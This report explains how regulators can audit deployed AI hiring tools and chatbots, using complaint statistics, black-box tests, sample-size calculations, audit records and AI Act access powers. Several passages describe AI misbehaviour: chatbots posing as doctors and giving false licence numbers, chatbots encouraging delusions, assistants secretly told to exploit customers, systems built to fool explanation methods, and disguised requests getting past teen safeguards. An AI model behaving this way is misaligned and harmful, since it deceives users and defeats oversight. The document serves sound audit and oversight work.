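Reports, logs and complaints are most useful in combination. If complaints about a tool rise from 100 in February to 200 in March while the applications it scores rise from 50,000 to 100,000, the complaint rate is unchanged at two per 1,000. But if complaints double while the number of applications stays the same, and the provider installed a new model on 3 March, the authority has a good reason to test that model.

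Records of how often users override a system help regulators classify it. A provider may say that its tool only assists recruiters and does not materially influence their decisions. That claim is hard to believe if recruiters depart from the tool's ranking in only one case out of 200. The figure is not conclusive, though, since recruiters may follow the ranking because they agree with it.

A hiring tool's errors are hard to count because nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have been good at the job, so its most harmful mistakes leave no record. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) describe this as a general problem in auditing systems in use, since the true answer is often late or missing. They propose treating an audit as a statistical estimate of the risk that a system breaks a defined limit, rather than as a pass or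 fail.

Comparing results by group requires data that many companies avoid collecting, such as applicants' ethnicity. The 2026 amendment makes collection somewhat easier by letting providers and deployers of all AI systems process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary. Applicants can still decline to answer, and those who decline may differ from those who answer.

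### Continuous feeds or data on request

An authority could receive telemetry continuously or ask for it when it has a reason. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) argues for continuous monitoring. She calls it a "compliance fiction" to assume that a system which passed an assessment still complies months later, because users' requests may change even if the software doesn't. Her open-source prototype uses AI models to score another model's answers against legal criteria as people use it, and refers an answer to a human when the scoring models disagree.

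Dussert's own test shows how unreliable those scores can be. She had four small models, all run on a laptop, answer a yes-or-no checklist about 49 exchanges, and compared their answers with existing annotations. The models agreed with the annotations between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time, and changing the order of the questions reduced one model's agreement by up to 25 percentage points. Guessing would agree half the time if the right answers were evenly split. Larger models would probably do better, but an authority would have to measure that before relying on their scores.

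Even accurate data would produce many false alarms. Suppose an authority receives weekly figures for 1,000 hiring tools and applies a statistical test that wrongly flags a compliant tool 5% of the time. If every tool complied, the authority would get about 50 false alarms a week, or 2,600 a year. It could reduce them by setting a stricter threshold or waiting for several bad weeks in a row, but it would then notice real faults later.

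A continuous feed also costs every provider money, though no one will ever investigate most of them. Raw logs would put millions of CVs in a government database, creating a serious privacy risk and an obvious target for hackers. Monthly totals avoid most of this risk, but they can still identify people in very small groups, such as when an employer had only two applicants over 60. The provider would have to merge these groups or leave them out, which would make bias at small employers harder to see.

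Collecting data on request takes less work, and an authority can ask for exactly what it needs. But the authority has to suspect something first, the request alerts the company, and the logs may already be gone. The best compromise is probably a short monthly summary and a notice of every model change, with detailed logs kept for well over six months and available on request. Airlines already pool flight data for safety analysis, so routine sharing has a precedent. For hiring tools, the notice of model changes would take the least work and might be the most useful part, since an authority would know when to test again.

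### What a study of 480 incidents found

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, tried to measure how often companies' monitoring and reporting leave any visible trace. They began with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and kept the 1,123 incidents from 2020 to 2026 that were relevant to governance after release. They then removed malicious misuse and misinformation, which left 568. Finally, they manually removed scams, impersonation, copyright disputes and other marginal cases, leaving 480.

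One study used automated text analysis to look for signs that companies had met nine provisions in three sets of rules, which were the AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary American framework for managing AI risk. For Article 73 of the AI Act, the program combined a marker of the incident's severity with evidence in the reports that someone had formally notified an authority. It labelled each incident "compliant", "partially compliant", "non-compliant" or "insufficient evidence".

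The researchers found no evidence of a report for 82.9% of the incidents to which they considered Article 73 applicable. They found no evidence of the monitoring required by Article 72 in 77.1% of all 480 incidents.

Neither figure measures how often companies broke the law. A company sends its incident report to an authority that must protect confidential information, and a newspaper article about the incident may not mention the report. A company that reported on the first day could therefore appear in the study to have done nothing. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that missing documents can reflect either a failure of governance or a limit of the public record, and that their coding does not replace a legal judgment. They leave comparing the coding with expert assessments to future research, so the coding's error rate is unknown.

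In addition, no company in the sample could have broken these duties, because the study dates from May 2026 and, even on the broadest reading, Articles 72 and 73 did not take effect until that August. Many of the incidents also happened outside the EU or involved systems that the Act would not treat as high-risk. The study measures how far public accounts mention the kind of reporting that the Act would later require.

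The researchers put most weight on a comparison between incidents that companies detected themselves and those that outsiders found. Companies detected only 24 of the 480 incidents (5%). Of these, 87.5% counted as fully or partly compliant with the monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% of the rest. This gap is weaker evidence for internal monitoring than it appears, because the program used how an incident came to light to help decide whether monitoring existed. Much of the difference is therefore built into the method. The researchers warn that the 24 cases may come from better-run companies, and that the database probably misses problems that companies find and fix quietly.

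The study shows that an authority could seldom tell from public sources alone whether a company had reported an incident or monitored its product. To find out, it would have to check its own files.

### Finding unusual patterns in complaints

Drug regulators have long collected reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients, but many people don't report them, and regulators often lack a good count of how many people took the drug. One way to work with such incomplete data is to look for disproportionality, meaning that one kind of complaint makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a product.

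Suppose authorities hold 400 complaints about one hiring tool, of which 40 allege age discrimination. They hold another 5,000 complaints about all other hiring tools, of which 100 allege it. The share is 10% for the first tool and 2% for the others:

(40 ÷ 400) ÷ (100 ÷ 5,000) = 0.10 ÷ 0.02 = 5

Age discrimination is five times as prominent in complaints about this tool. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.5 to 7.1. If the authority had only four age complaints among 40, the ratio would still be 5, but the interval would run from about 1.9 to 13. In drug safety, a common rule of thumb is to investigate only when there are at least three reports and a ratio of at least 2, along with a test for chance.

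A ratio of 5 does not mean that the tool is five times as likely to discriminate, because the calculation doesn't include how many people applied through each tool. It also assumes that people are about equally inclined to report age discrimination, relative to other problems, whichever tool rejected them. A newspaper article about one tool can make that assumption false within a day by prompting more of its applicants to report age discrimination.

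The ratio can also change for reasons unrelated to age. Suppose the provider fixes a fault that made its application form crash, and the other complaints about the tool fall from 360 to 60. Age complaints then make up 40 of 100, and the ratio rises from 5 to 20, although the tool treats older applicants exactly as before. The ratio can also fall because another product in the comparison group is worse. If, instead of the fix, a rival tool adds 500 complaints, all about age, the comparison share rises to 600 of 5,500, and the first tool's ratio falls from 5 to about 0.9, which would look normal.

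Duplicates are another problem, especially if a campaign group gives its members a complaint to copy. Also, a drug usually keeps the same formula from one year to the next, whereas a hiring tool may go through four models in a year. An authority should calculate the ratio separately for each version if it can, which again requires knowing when the tool changed.

The method also depends on collecting many reports in one place. The Commission will receive notice of serious incidents from every member state, but ordinary complaints will stay with 27 sets of national authorities unless those authorities agree to share them and use the same categories.

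### Estimating how many incidents nobody reported

A second method uses the overlap between two lists of incidents to estimate how many are on neither. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later count the marked fish in a second catch.

Suppose an authority has received complaints about 120 separate incidents with hiring tools in a year, and a search of press reports finds 90. Thirty incidents are on both lists. The complaints therefore include 30 of the 90 press incidents, or a third. If they also include a third of all incidents, the total is three times 120:

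120 × 90 ÷ 30 = 360

The two lists together contain 180 different incidents (120 + 90 − 30), so about 180 more would be missing from both. Even if every assumption holds, the small overlap leaves a 95% range of roughly 270 to 440 for the total number of incidents.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the lists are independent. Journalists look for people who have complained, and people complain after reading the news. Suppose reporters found 15 of the 30 shared incidents only because the complainants contacted them. Without those 15, the press list has 75 incidents, of which 15 are also complaints, and the estimate becomes 120 × 75 ÷ 15 = 600. Such links make the simple estimate too low. The estimate is too high if people who complain to an authority then avoid the press, perhaps because a lawyer has told them to.

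The authority also has to recognise when two records describe the same incident. A complaint may name the employer while the press report names only the software. If officials spotted only 20 of the 30 true matches, they would estimate 540 incidents instead of 360. Both lists have to cover the same period and countries and use the same definition of an incident.

Finally, the method assumes that every incident has a similar chance of getting onto a given list. If a tool ranks an applicant 200th and she never learns that software scored her, her case has almost no chance of appearing on either list, so the estimate of 360 leaves out most cases like hers. A third list, such as cases known to trade unions, would let statisticians check whether some of the lists depend on each other, but it would not help with incidents that nobody noticed, which an authority can find only by testing the product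 itself.

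## Testing a product from the outside

An official can test many AI products as a customer would, without the provider's help. In a black-box test, the tester sees only a system's inputs and outputs, such as a CV and its score or a question and a chatbot's answer. The test can reveal faults that nobody has complained about, but it rarely shows what causes them. Anyone can start testing a consumer chatbot within minutes. A hiring tool is harder to reach because its customers are employers, so an official has to apply for jobs at a company that uses it or sign up as an employer. EU market surveillance law helps by letting authorities buy products under a cover identity.

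### The steps of a black-box test

*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) is an audit of how five consumer chatbots treat children, and it covered every step a regulator would need. The researchers started from the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, an American law that requires online services to get a parent's consent to collect personal information from a child under 13. The law applies if the service is aimed at children or has "actual knowledge" that the user is under 13. The companies behind ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity also bar children under 13 in their own policies, although Google allows supervised accounts.

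Nobody can observe "actual knowledge" from outside, so the researchers recorded whether the chatbot estimated the user's age as under 13 and whether it then stopped the chat. A provider could object that guessing an age on request is different from knowing it. That objection is weaker when the user has typed "i am 9 years old". Even so, the test fits the companies' own policies better than it fits the statute.

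The next step is to choose the inputs. The researchers wrote messages as if from children aged 5, 7, 9 and 11, with spelling mistakes to suit each age. Some messages gave the child's age or school year, and others only hinted at the child's age, for example by mentioning a television programme. The researchers knew of no collection of real children's chats, so it is unclear how typical these messages are. After each message they asked the chatbot to guess the user's age, and they ended each chat by requesting a short poem about dogs, to see whether it still answered.

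A script typed the messages into the public websites. It opened a new private browser session for each experiment and did not log in, so that one chat could not influence the next. As a result, the audit could not detect protections that work only for signed-in users.

A tester also has to record the date, the time, the settings and whatever model name the product displays, because results can go out of date within months. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) measured how chatbots respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In August 2025, one version of GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as encouraging a delusion, as protective behaviour, such as suggesting outside help. In October, tests through the same access point, under the same model name, found roughly the reverse.

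An unchanged system can answer the same question differently, so testers need to repeat each test. The age audit ran every experiment three times. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini standard test questions five times each. On average, in about one in 20 pairs of runs of the same question, the chatbot was right in one run and wrong in the other.

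Then someone has to score the answers. In the age audit, two researchers labelled a third of the answers by hand, and an AI model labelled the rest. The model's labels matched the researchers' on 94% of the answers both had labelled. That is probably good enough for a simple question, such as whether the chat stopped, but not for finding rare failures. When violations are rare, even an accurate scorer's flags will mostly be false alarms, as with the automated screening of hiring tools. A person therefore has to read everything the model flags and a random sample of what it passes.

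Human scorers are also an imperfect standard. The two human graders in Kirgis and colleagues' study agreed only moderately on how strongly a chatbot showed behaviours such as flattery. Their scores had a correlation of 0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The study's main results stayed the same whichever grader's scores the researchers used.

The last step is to state the result with its uncertainty. None of the five chatbots blocked a child in any of the 1,050 experiments. The researchers posed as children in 720 of these, and the chatbots recognised a child in about 400 of those 720. Dividing three by 400, as for inspections that find no violation, gives an upper limit of about 0.8% on how often the chatbots block a child they have recognised. For a single chatbot, with about 80 such chats, the limit is about 4%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the chats include repeats of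 the same messages and real children may write differently.

### How many queries a test needs

The number of queries depends on whether the tester is looking for a rare failure or comparing two groups. Suppose a chatbot gives a prohibited answer once in every 1,000 conversations. The chance of seeing no such answer in *n* independent conversations is 0.999 to the power of *n*. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this has to fall to 5%:

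n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

If a product gives a prohibited answer to one query in 1,000, a tester needs 2,995 queries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. With 1,000 queries, the chance is about 63%. If the scorer misses one prohibited answer in five, the tester needs about 3,740 queries for the same 95% chance. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours to avoid overloading the companies' services, and at that pace 2,995 queries would take about 60 hours. More than 900 million people use ChatGPT every week. If each had one conversation, a failure rate of one in 1,000 would mean more than 900,000 failures a week.

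Comparing two groups requires a different calculation. Suppose a hiring tool approves 50% of men and 45% of equally qualified women. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting this gap, which statisticians call 80% power, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no gap. The number of applications needed in each group is approximately:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560

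The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Smaller gaps take many more applications to detect. For a gap of two points, 50% against 48%, the tester would need about 9,800 applications per group.

A tester who can submit the same CV twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, needs far fewer submissions than one who compares different applicants. Only pairs with different outcomes provide evidence of a gap. If the tool approves only the man in 10% of pairs and only the woman in 5%, the tester needs about 470 pairs to detect the five-point gap. If the tool is erratic and 30% of pairs have different outcomes, detecting a gap of the same size takes about 940 pairs.

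These figures assume that each case, or each pair, adds independent information. Suppose a tester makes 1,560 applications for each group by writing 156 CVs and producing ten slightly different versions of each. The tool will probably treat the versions similarly. If the correlation between versions of the same CV is 0.3, the effective sample size is 1,560 divided by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3, or about 420 independent applications. Writing more CVs would help much more than producing more versions. Similarly, *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of how 18 chatbots respond to teenagers, has 32,555 simulated conversations, but they come from only 106 basic scenarios.

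The calculations also assume that the tester fixes the questions and the sample size in advance. Someone who checks the results after each of five equal batches, and stops as soon as the gap looks significant, has about a 14% risk of a false alarm instead of 5%. Statisticians have stricter thresholds for tests where the results are checked several times. A tester who changes each question in response to the last answer will find failures faster, but the share of questions that trigger a failure is a poor guide to how often ordinary users meet the problem. To estimate that, the tester has to run a new test with inputs drawn from ordinary use.

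### What each kind of test can show

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Paired applications | That a tool treats two nearly identical people differently | Whether it disadvantages a group through real differences between CVs, such as career breaks |
| Simulated user accounts | That a product gives a child or a patient an unlawful answer | How often real users get such an answer |
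| Programmed queries | A pattern across many standard questions, such as one-sided advice | Faults that appear only in long conversations |
| Automated red-teaming | That a safeguard fails under pressure | How common the failure is in ordinary use |

An outside test can give an official good reason to ask for a provider's technical file and test report, but it cannot show that the file is missing or that the report is false.

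Paired applications are older than AI hiring tools. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) traces them to studies in which economists answered real job advertisements with matched fictitious applications, some under distinctively White names and some under distinctively Black ones. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) adapts the design to language models, using 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for 6,006 real job postings. The second paper tests how the models score candidates, so its results do not directly apply to a commercial tool that hides names or uses its own cut-off.

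A CV can reveal a person's sex even when the name is hidden. Amazon's internal recruiting tool reportedly learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". If a tool never sees names, a test that changes only the name would miss this kind of bias, so the official should also vary details such as membership of a women's chess club. If the official applies through an employer's website, a rejection may come from a recruiter rather than the tool. The official can avoid this problem by signing up as an employer and looking at the tool's scores directly.

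If a law prohibits an act outright, a single conversation through a simulated account can be enough to allege a violation. Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI developer, alleging chatbots claimed to be medical professionals* (2026) reports that a state investigator opened an account on Character.AI, a role-playing service, and told a chatbot called Emilie, a "doctor of psychiatry", that he felt sad and empty. According to the state's lawsuit, the chatbot said it could prescribe medication and gave him an invalid Pennsylvania licence number. The state argues that this breaks its Medical Practice Act, and it can make that argument without knowing how often such conversations happen.

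A reporter later repeated the test on other services. In *multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*, White (2026) identified ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots and found five that gave false licence numbers. On some services, he had to write a description of a doctor before he could talk to one. A provider could argue that the user invented the doctor in those cases, so an investigator should record which characters the service already offered.

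Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, is using simulated accounts more systematically. Its *Transparency notice* (2026) announced that staff would create fictional accounts for users aged 13 to 17 and for adults on services including ChatGPT and Grok, following a fixed protocol. Comparing the two kinds of account can show whether a service treats teenagers differently. Ofcom expects to finish by the end of 2026 and publish its findings soon afterwards.

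Programmed queries are most useful when the tester already knows what a good answer looks like. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority compared four chatbots with two established online voting guides. The chatbots put one of the same two parties first in more than 56% of cases, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). The Jakarta Post (2025) reported that some other parties hardly ever came up, even when the user's stated views matched theirs exactly. The failures on exact matches are the strongest part of the evidence, because the mix of views that the authority chose to test can't explain them.

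In automated red-teaming, one AI model tries to make another fail. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested nine chatbots by having a model play vulnerable users in conversations of up to ten turns. The software it used also lets the tester rewind a conversation and try a different message, or write the beginning of the chatbot's answer. These features help find weaknesses, but a provider can fairly object that few customers use its product that way.

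How a tester words the messages can greatly change the result. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT with accounts set up for 13-year-olds. The share of harmful responses rose to 82% after the group's researchers disguised risky requests, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026). That is good evidence that a determined teenager can get around the safeguards, but not that 82% of the answers teenagers receive are harmful.

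Simulated users can also make a product look safer than it is. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that they tend to reveal more about themselves than real people do and are more easily satisfied. Even small differences in how they react affect the results. In *SAFE-Teen*, chatbots overstepped limits on subjects such as diagnosis and medication 10 to 12 percentage points more often when the simulated teenager objected to an answer. An authority should therefore include difficult users in its simulations and compare the simulated conversations with real ones wherever it can lawfully obtain them.

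### Testing the model instead of the product

Testers often send questions through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. This is cheaper than working through a website, but testers usually reach the underlying model without the instructions, filters and other software that a company adds to its product.

Wang and colleagues sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chat website, within seconds of each other. Scores were on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, but the gap varied widely. On a test of whether the chatbot sides with the user in a moral dispute, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better through the API. On a test of social bias, the newer of two ChatGPT versions did better than the older one through the API but worse on the website. A regulator that used the API to decide which version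 needed a closer look could have chosen the wrong one.

The researchers then tried to reproduce the websites' behaviour by giving the API published copies of the hidden instructions that companies give their chatbots. This made the API's answers about as variable as the websites', but it hardly changed the gap in accuracy. The researchers could not confirm that the API and the websites used the same model, so a difference between models may explain some of the gap. Whatever the cause, a regulator needs evidence about what users receive.

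Testing through the API can make a chat product seem either more or less harmful than it is. In Kirgis and colleagues' 56 conversations, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the chat website, while GPT-5 showed somewhat less through the API. A regulator therefore cannot apply a standard correction to API results.

The company that deploys a model can also cause the violation. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) examines assistants whose operators secretly instruct them to exploit customers' vulnerabilities. Testing the model alone would not reveal the violation, because it comes from the operator's instructions. An official has to test the assistant on the operator's website, and may need to test several operators that use the same model.

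If that is impractical, a tester can build a copy of the product from the same model and similar instructions. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) advises using the copy only after a small manual test confirms that it behaves like the original. For most hiring tools, building a copy would be guesswork because outsiders don't know how the provider turns a CV into a score. A test of the real product is also unreliable if the provider recognises the tester and gives better answers.

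### What an audit of a Barcelona employment agency found

An auditor can also examine decisions that a system has already helped to make. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) studied Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, which used a commercial platform called TalentClue to search for candidates. The agency supplied about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Neither the agency nor the auditor could see how TalentClue matched and ranked people.

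The overall hiring figures looked fair. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the agency's shortlists showed clear gaps once Galdón-Clavell separated the kinds of job:

| Kind of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
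| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |

Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of the total figures would have missed these disparities. That is true of total hires, but part of the contrast comes from comparing total hires with shortlists in particular groups. The overall shortlisting rates for men and women differed by about 6.5 percentage points in 2017, and the gap narrowed to less than 1.3 points by 2022. An auditor who checked the overall shortlisting rates in 2017 would have seen a problem without dividing the jobs into categories.

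People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, but the records contain almost none. The agency may have failed to reach them or excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data. Galdón-Clavell found the gap by comparing the records with official labour statistics. Comparing scores within the records could not have revealed it.

The audit could not establish what caused the gaps. The records contain nothing about candidates' skills or experience, and 24% lack the candidate's gender. TalentClue lets staff filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency did not record whether they did so or which search words they used. The statistical tests also treat every record as independent, although the same person can appear in many records, so the results are less certain than they would be with half a million independent records. The gaps are still large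 enough to justify an investigation, which should start with the sex and age filters.

### Explaining a system from its past decisions

Records like Barcelona's can show that a gap exists. In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to find which details best predict a system's decisions, using only its past inputs and outputs.

Common methods of explaining AI decisions, such as SHAP and LIME, repeatedly change an input and measure how the output changes. By default, SHAP needs about 500 extra queries for each decision it explains, and LIME needs about 5,000. An official who has only a file of old decisions can't make those queries. The usual solution is to train a second model to imitate the system and then query the imitation.

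Rule of Thumb instead fits one formula to all the past decisions:

C(x) ≈ F(f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + G)

For a hiring tool, C(x) is its decision on application x. Each f is the number of points that one detail, such as years of experience or a career break, adds or subtracts. G is the starting point when nothing is known about the applicant, and F turns the total into a probability. While fitting the formula, the computer repeatedly hides a random selection of the details, so the points have to give a reasonable prediction however much is known. If the tool approves 30% of applicants overall, and learning only that someone has had a career break lowers the prediction to 15%, the career break is an important detail.

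Rawal and colleagues tested Rule of Thumb by repeating an audit of Amazon's product rankings by The Markup, a news organisation. They trained several imitation models, which predicted the rankings with similar accuracy (69% to 72%). But SHAP and LIME gave different explanations depending on which imitation they examined, so Amazon could have disputed an unwelcome finding by choosing another imitation. Rule of Thumb identified Amazon's own brands as the most important factor, as The Markup's model had, and also found that it mattered whether Amazon itself was the seller.

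The method could suit regulators that can see a system's past outputs but can't run new inputs through it. Rawal and colleagues argue that the AI Act sometimes leaves authorities in this position. The method also worked on systems built to deceive SHAP and LIME. In each of ten experiments with such systems, it identified the hidden factor, such as race or gender, as the most important in more than 89% of explanations.

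Its results are predictions, though, and don't establish causes. If a hiring tool marks down part-time work, and women more often work part-time, being a woman may predict rejection even if the tool never uses an applicant's sex. The formula also adds up the effect of each detail separately, so it could miss a tool that penalises only women over 45 unless the auditor enters that combination as its own detail. And it can't find a factor that nobody recorded. Authorities can best use the method to decide which paired tests to run or which documents to request.

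### Matching the measurement to the law

Neither the size of a gap nor how well it was measured is enough alone to determine whether it is lawful. The hiring tool that approves 50% of men and 45% of women has an impact ratio of 0.9, above the American benchmark of 0.8, although a large enough test would show that the gap is real. Galdón-Clavell notes that neither EU nor Spanish law has an equivalent numerical threshold. An inspector in Barcelona therefore can't treat a ratio of 0.79 as illegal and 0.83 as legal.

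EU law distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination, which require different tests. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex. Paired applications are well suited to detecting it because they differ only in that characteristic, and repeating the pairs helps to rule out chance. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. A tool that marks down career breaks could pass every paired test in which only the name changes and still discriminate indirectly. To detect this, an official needs the tool's results for real applicants or a set of CVs that reflects how men's and women's careers differ.

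Choosing a different measure can reverse the conclusion of an audit. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the software wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than White ones. The developer replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims could be true of the same data. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool generally can't wrongly rate people as high-risk and as low-risk equally often in both groups while also making each score mean the same chance of reoffending.

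An authority should decide which legal claim it is testing before it collects any data, and choose a measure that fits the claim. Otherwise it may be tempted to report whichever measure is least favourable to the product, and the provider will respond with the one that favours it most. Even if a suitable measure shows an indirect disadvantage, the provider or employer can defend it by showing that the rule behind it is necessary and serves a legitimate aim. If a tool lowers applicants' scores for career breaks, for example, they would have to explain what the breaks indicate about someone's ability to do the job. An official can't judge that defence from the tool's scores alone and also needs to see the evidence on which the provider based the rule.

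## Obtaining documents, data and access to the model

A provider that defends marking down applicants for career breaks will hold the evidence in its own files. An authority has to get information from the company to check that defence, or to learn the cause of a gap found by an outside test. This can range from reading one document to spending weeks with the company's engineers. Deeper access can reveal more kinds of violation, but it takes more skill to use and exposes more trade secrets, so the law often requires officials to justify it.

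### What each level of access can reveal

Documents are easier to obtain than data or access to the model. For a hiring tool, they include the technical file, the instructions for use and the results of the provider's own tests. They can reveal violations that no outside test can, such as a missing file or a fault that the provider recorded but did not fix. An outside tester might discover that the tool rarely shortlists older applicants, but only the provider's records would show that its managers had known about this for a year.

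Training and test data let an official check the figures in those documents. Suppose the provider reports that its tool agreed with expert recruiters on 80% of 10,000 test CVs. The official finds that 4,000 of these CVs were also in the training data. The tool agreed with the experts on 95% of the CVs it had already seen and on 70% of the other 6,000:

0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%

The figure that matters for new applicants is 70%. The documents alone would not have revealed this.

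Logs show how employers used the tool after its release, which test data do not cover. An employer might choose a cut-off score that the provider never tested, or use a tool meant for outside applicants to rank its own staff for promotion. Time stamps can also show whether human oversight is real, since a recruiter who confirms 400 rejections in three minutes has not read the CVs.

A private interface lets officials submit their own CVs, including from kinds of applicant who never appear in the logs. It can also return the exact score when an ordinary test would show only who passed. Suppose a tool marks women down by two points on average, scores have a standard deviation of 16, and the cut-off is the median. About 45% of women would then pass instead of 50%. An official who sees only passes and failures needs roughly 500 matched pairs of CVs for an 80% chance of detecting this. If the official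 can see the scores, and the difference within pairs has a standard deviation of eight points, far fewer pairs are enough:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 8² ÷ 2² ≈ 125

Source code can reveal rules that the official's test CVs never trigger, such as an instruction to skip applicants over a certain age that runs only if an employer ticks a box. It can also show that an "engagement" score takes its input from software that analyses faces. But in a system that learns from data, the code mostly describes how to carry out the calculation. The tool's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, contain what it learned from past hiring decisions, so an official could read all the code without finding out whether the tool marks applicants down for career breaks.

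Experts who have the weights can run their own copy of the model and examine its internal calculations. They might find an internal signal that tracks an applicant's sex even when the CV doesn't mention it. If changing that signal changes the score, the tool is using sex or something closely related to it, which an outside tester could only infer. Experts can also train the copy a little further, which is called fine-tuning. If a language model refuses to help with a cyberattack, fine-tuning may show that it has the skill to do so. A provider that had reported the skill as absent would have given the regulator a false risk assessment.

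A model's weights do not include the filters, alarms, security rules and staff that surround the model in use, and some legal duties concern these. For example, a company may have a written procedure for stopping an AI agent that attacks an outside computer. To find out whether anyone followed it, an official needs access to the running system and to the engineers who were on duty. Staff can also explain why a risk assessment omitted a worrying test result.

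More intrusive access does not always provide the information that simpler access does. An expert who has a tool's weights can't tell from them which employers used it for promotions. The auditor of Barcelona's employment agency could not see how the software ranked people, but the agency's records were enough to show where women were falling behind.

### Whether testing from outside is enough

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that rigorous audits require more than black-box testing. They compare it with two kinds of deeper access. "White-box" access covers a model's weights and internal calculations. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the company built and uses the system, such as documents, data, code and the results of internal tests.

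They first argue that a language model can receive a practically unlimited range of messages, so testers see its response to only a tiny fraction of them, and a failure with an unusual trigger can stay hidden. Experts who have the weights can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for a failure instead of guessing. A black-box tester also sees only the combined result of all the system's parts, so if a chatbot refuses a request, the tester may not be able to tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the answer. Explanations based only on outputs can be misleading, as with the conflicting explanations of Amazon's product rankings. And when a black-box test finds a fault, it gives engineers little help in locating the cause.

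Several investigations have nevertheless succeeded without inside access. Pennsylvania's investigator alleged that a chatbot was posing as a doctor after a single conversation with it. The Dutch data protection authority sent chatbots standard questions and showed that they gave lopsided voting advice. In both cases the output itself was the problem, so the investigators didn't need to know what caused it.

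These successes are compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, because they all involve finding a fault. An outside test that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. Even 3,000 clean conversations would provide almost no evidence about a failure that depends on a phrase none of the testers typed. Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose what access they had, so that readers can judge how much weight to give a favourable result.

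White-box methods are also limited, because researchers still can't reliably explain most of what happens inside a large model, and few authorities employ anyone who could try. For an ordinary hiring tool, an official would probably learn more from the test data and logs than from the weights. The case for obtaining weights is strongest for the most capable general-purpose models, where even a very rare failure could do great harm.

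### What national authorities can demand

National authorities get their main access powers for high-risk systems from Article 74 of the AI Act, *Market Surveillance and Control of AI Systems in the Union Market*. Paragraph 12 requires providers to give authorities full access to the documentation and the data used to develop the system, as far as they need these for their work. Officials can get this access remotely where appropriate.

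The thirteenth paragraph covers source code. The authority has to give reasons for its request and meet two conditions:

- It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
- It has exhausted the tests and checks that it could base on the provider's data and documents, or these have proved insufficient.

Suppose an authority obtains a hiring tool's technical file and data in January. In February it repeats the provider's bias test and gets the same favourable result, but it still can't explain why no applicant over 55 has reached a shortlist. It then has a good case for seeing the code that filters applications. The provider could have refused such a request in January, before the authority had run any checks. It might still refuse in February and propose another test, because the Act does not specify how many checks are enough. An authority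 should therefore record each check and the question it left unanswered.

The first condition refers only to the requirements for high-risk systems, not to the Act's bans, so it does not clearly cover an official who wants the code to find out whether a tool secretly infers emotions at work. That official would have to rely on the EU's general market surveillance regulation of 2019, which lets authorities demand technical information and access to embedded software when they need it to assess compliance. It also lets them reverse-engineer product samples.

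*Article 21 Cooperation with competent authorities* requires a provider to hand over the logs it controls when an authority makes a reasoned request. If the employer holds the logs, the authority can ask the employer for them, because Article 74 extends the powers in the 2019 regulation to everyone the Act covers, including deployers. The access powers for high-risk systems will be of little use against hiring tools before December 2027.

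### Requests, orders and inspections by the AI Office

*Article 75a* gives the AI Office the powers of a national authority, and several more, over the finished AI systems it supervises, such as a hiring tool that OpenAI might build on its own model. The 2026 amendment added this article to the Act.

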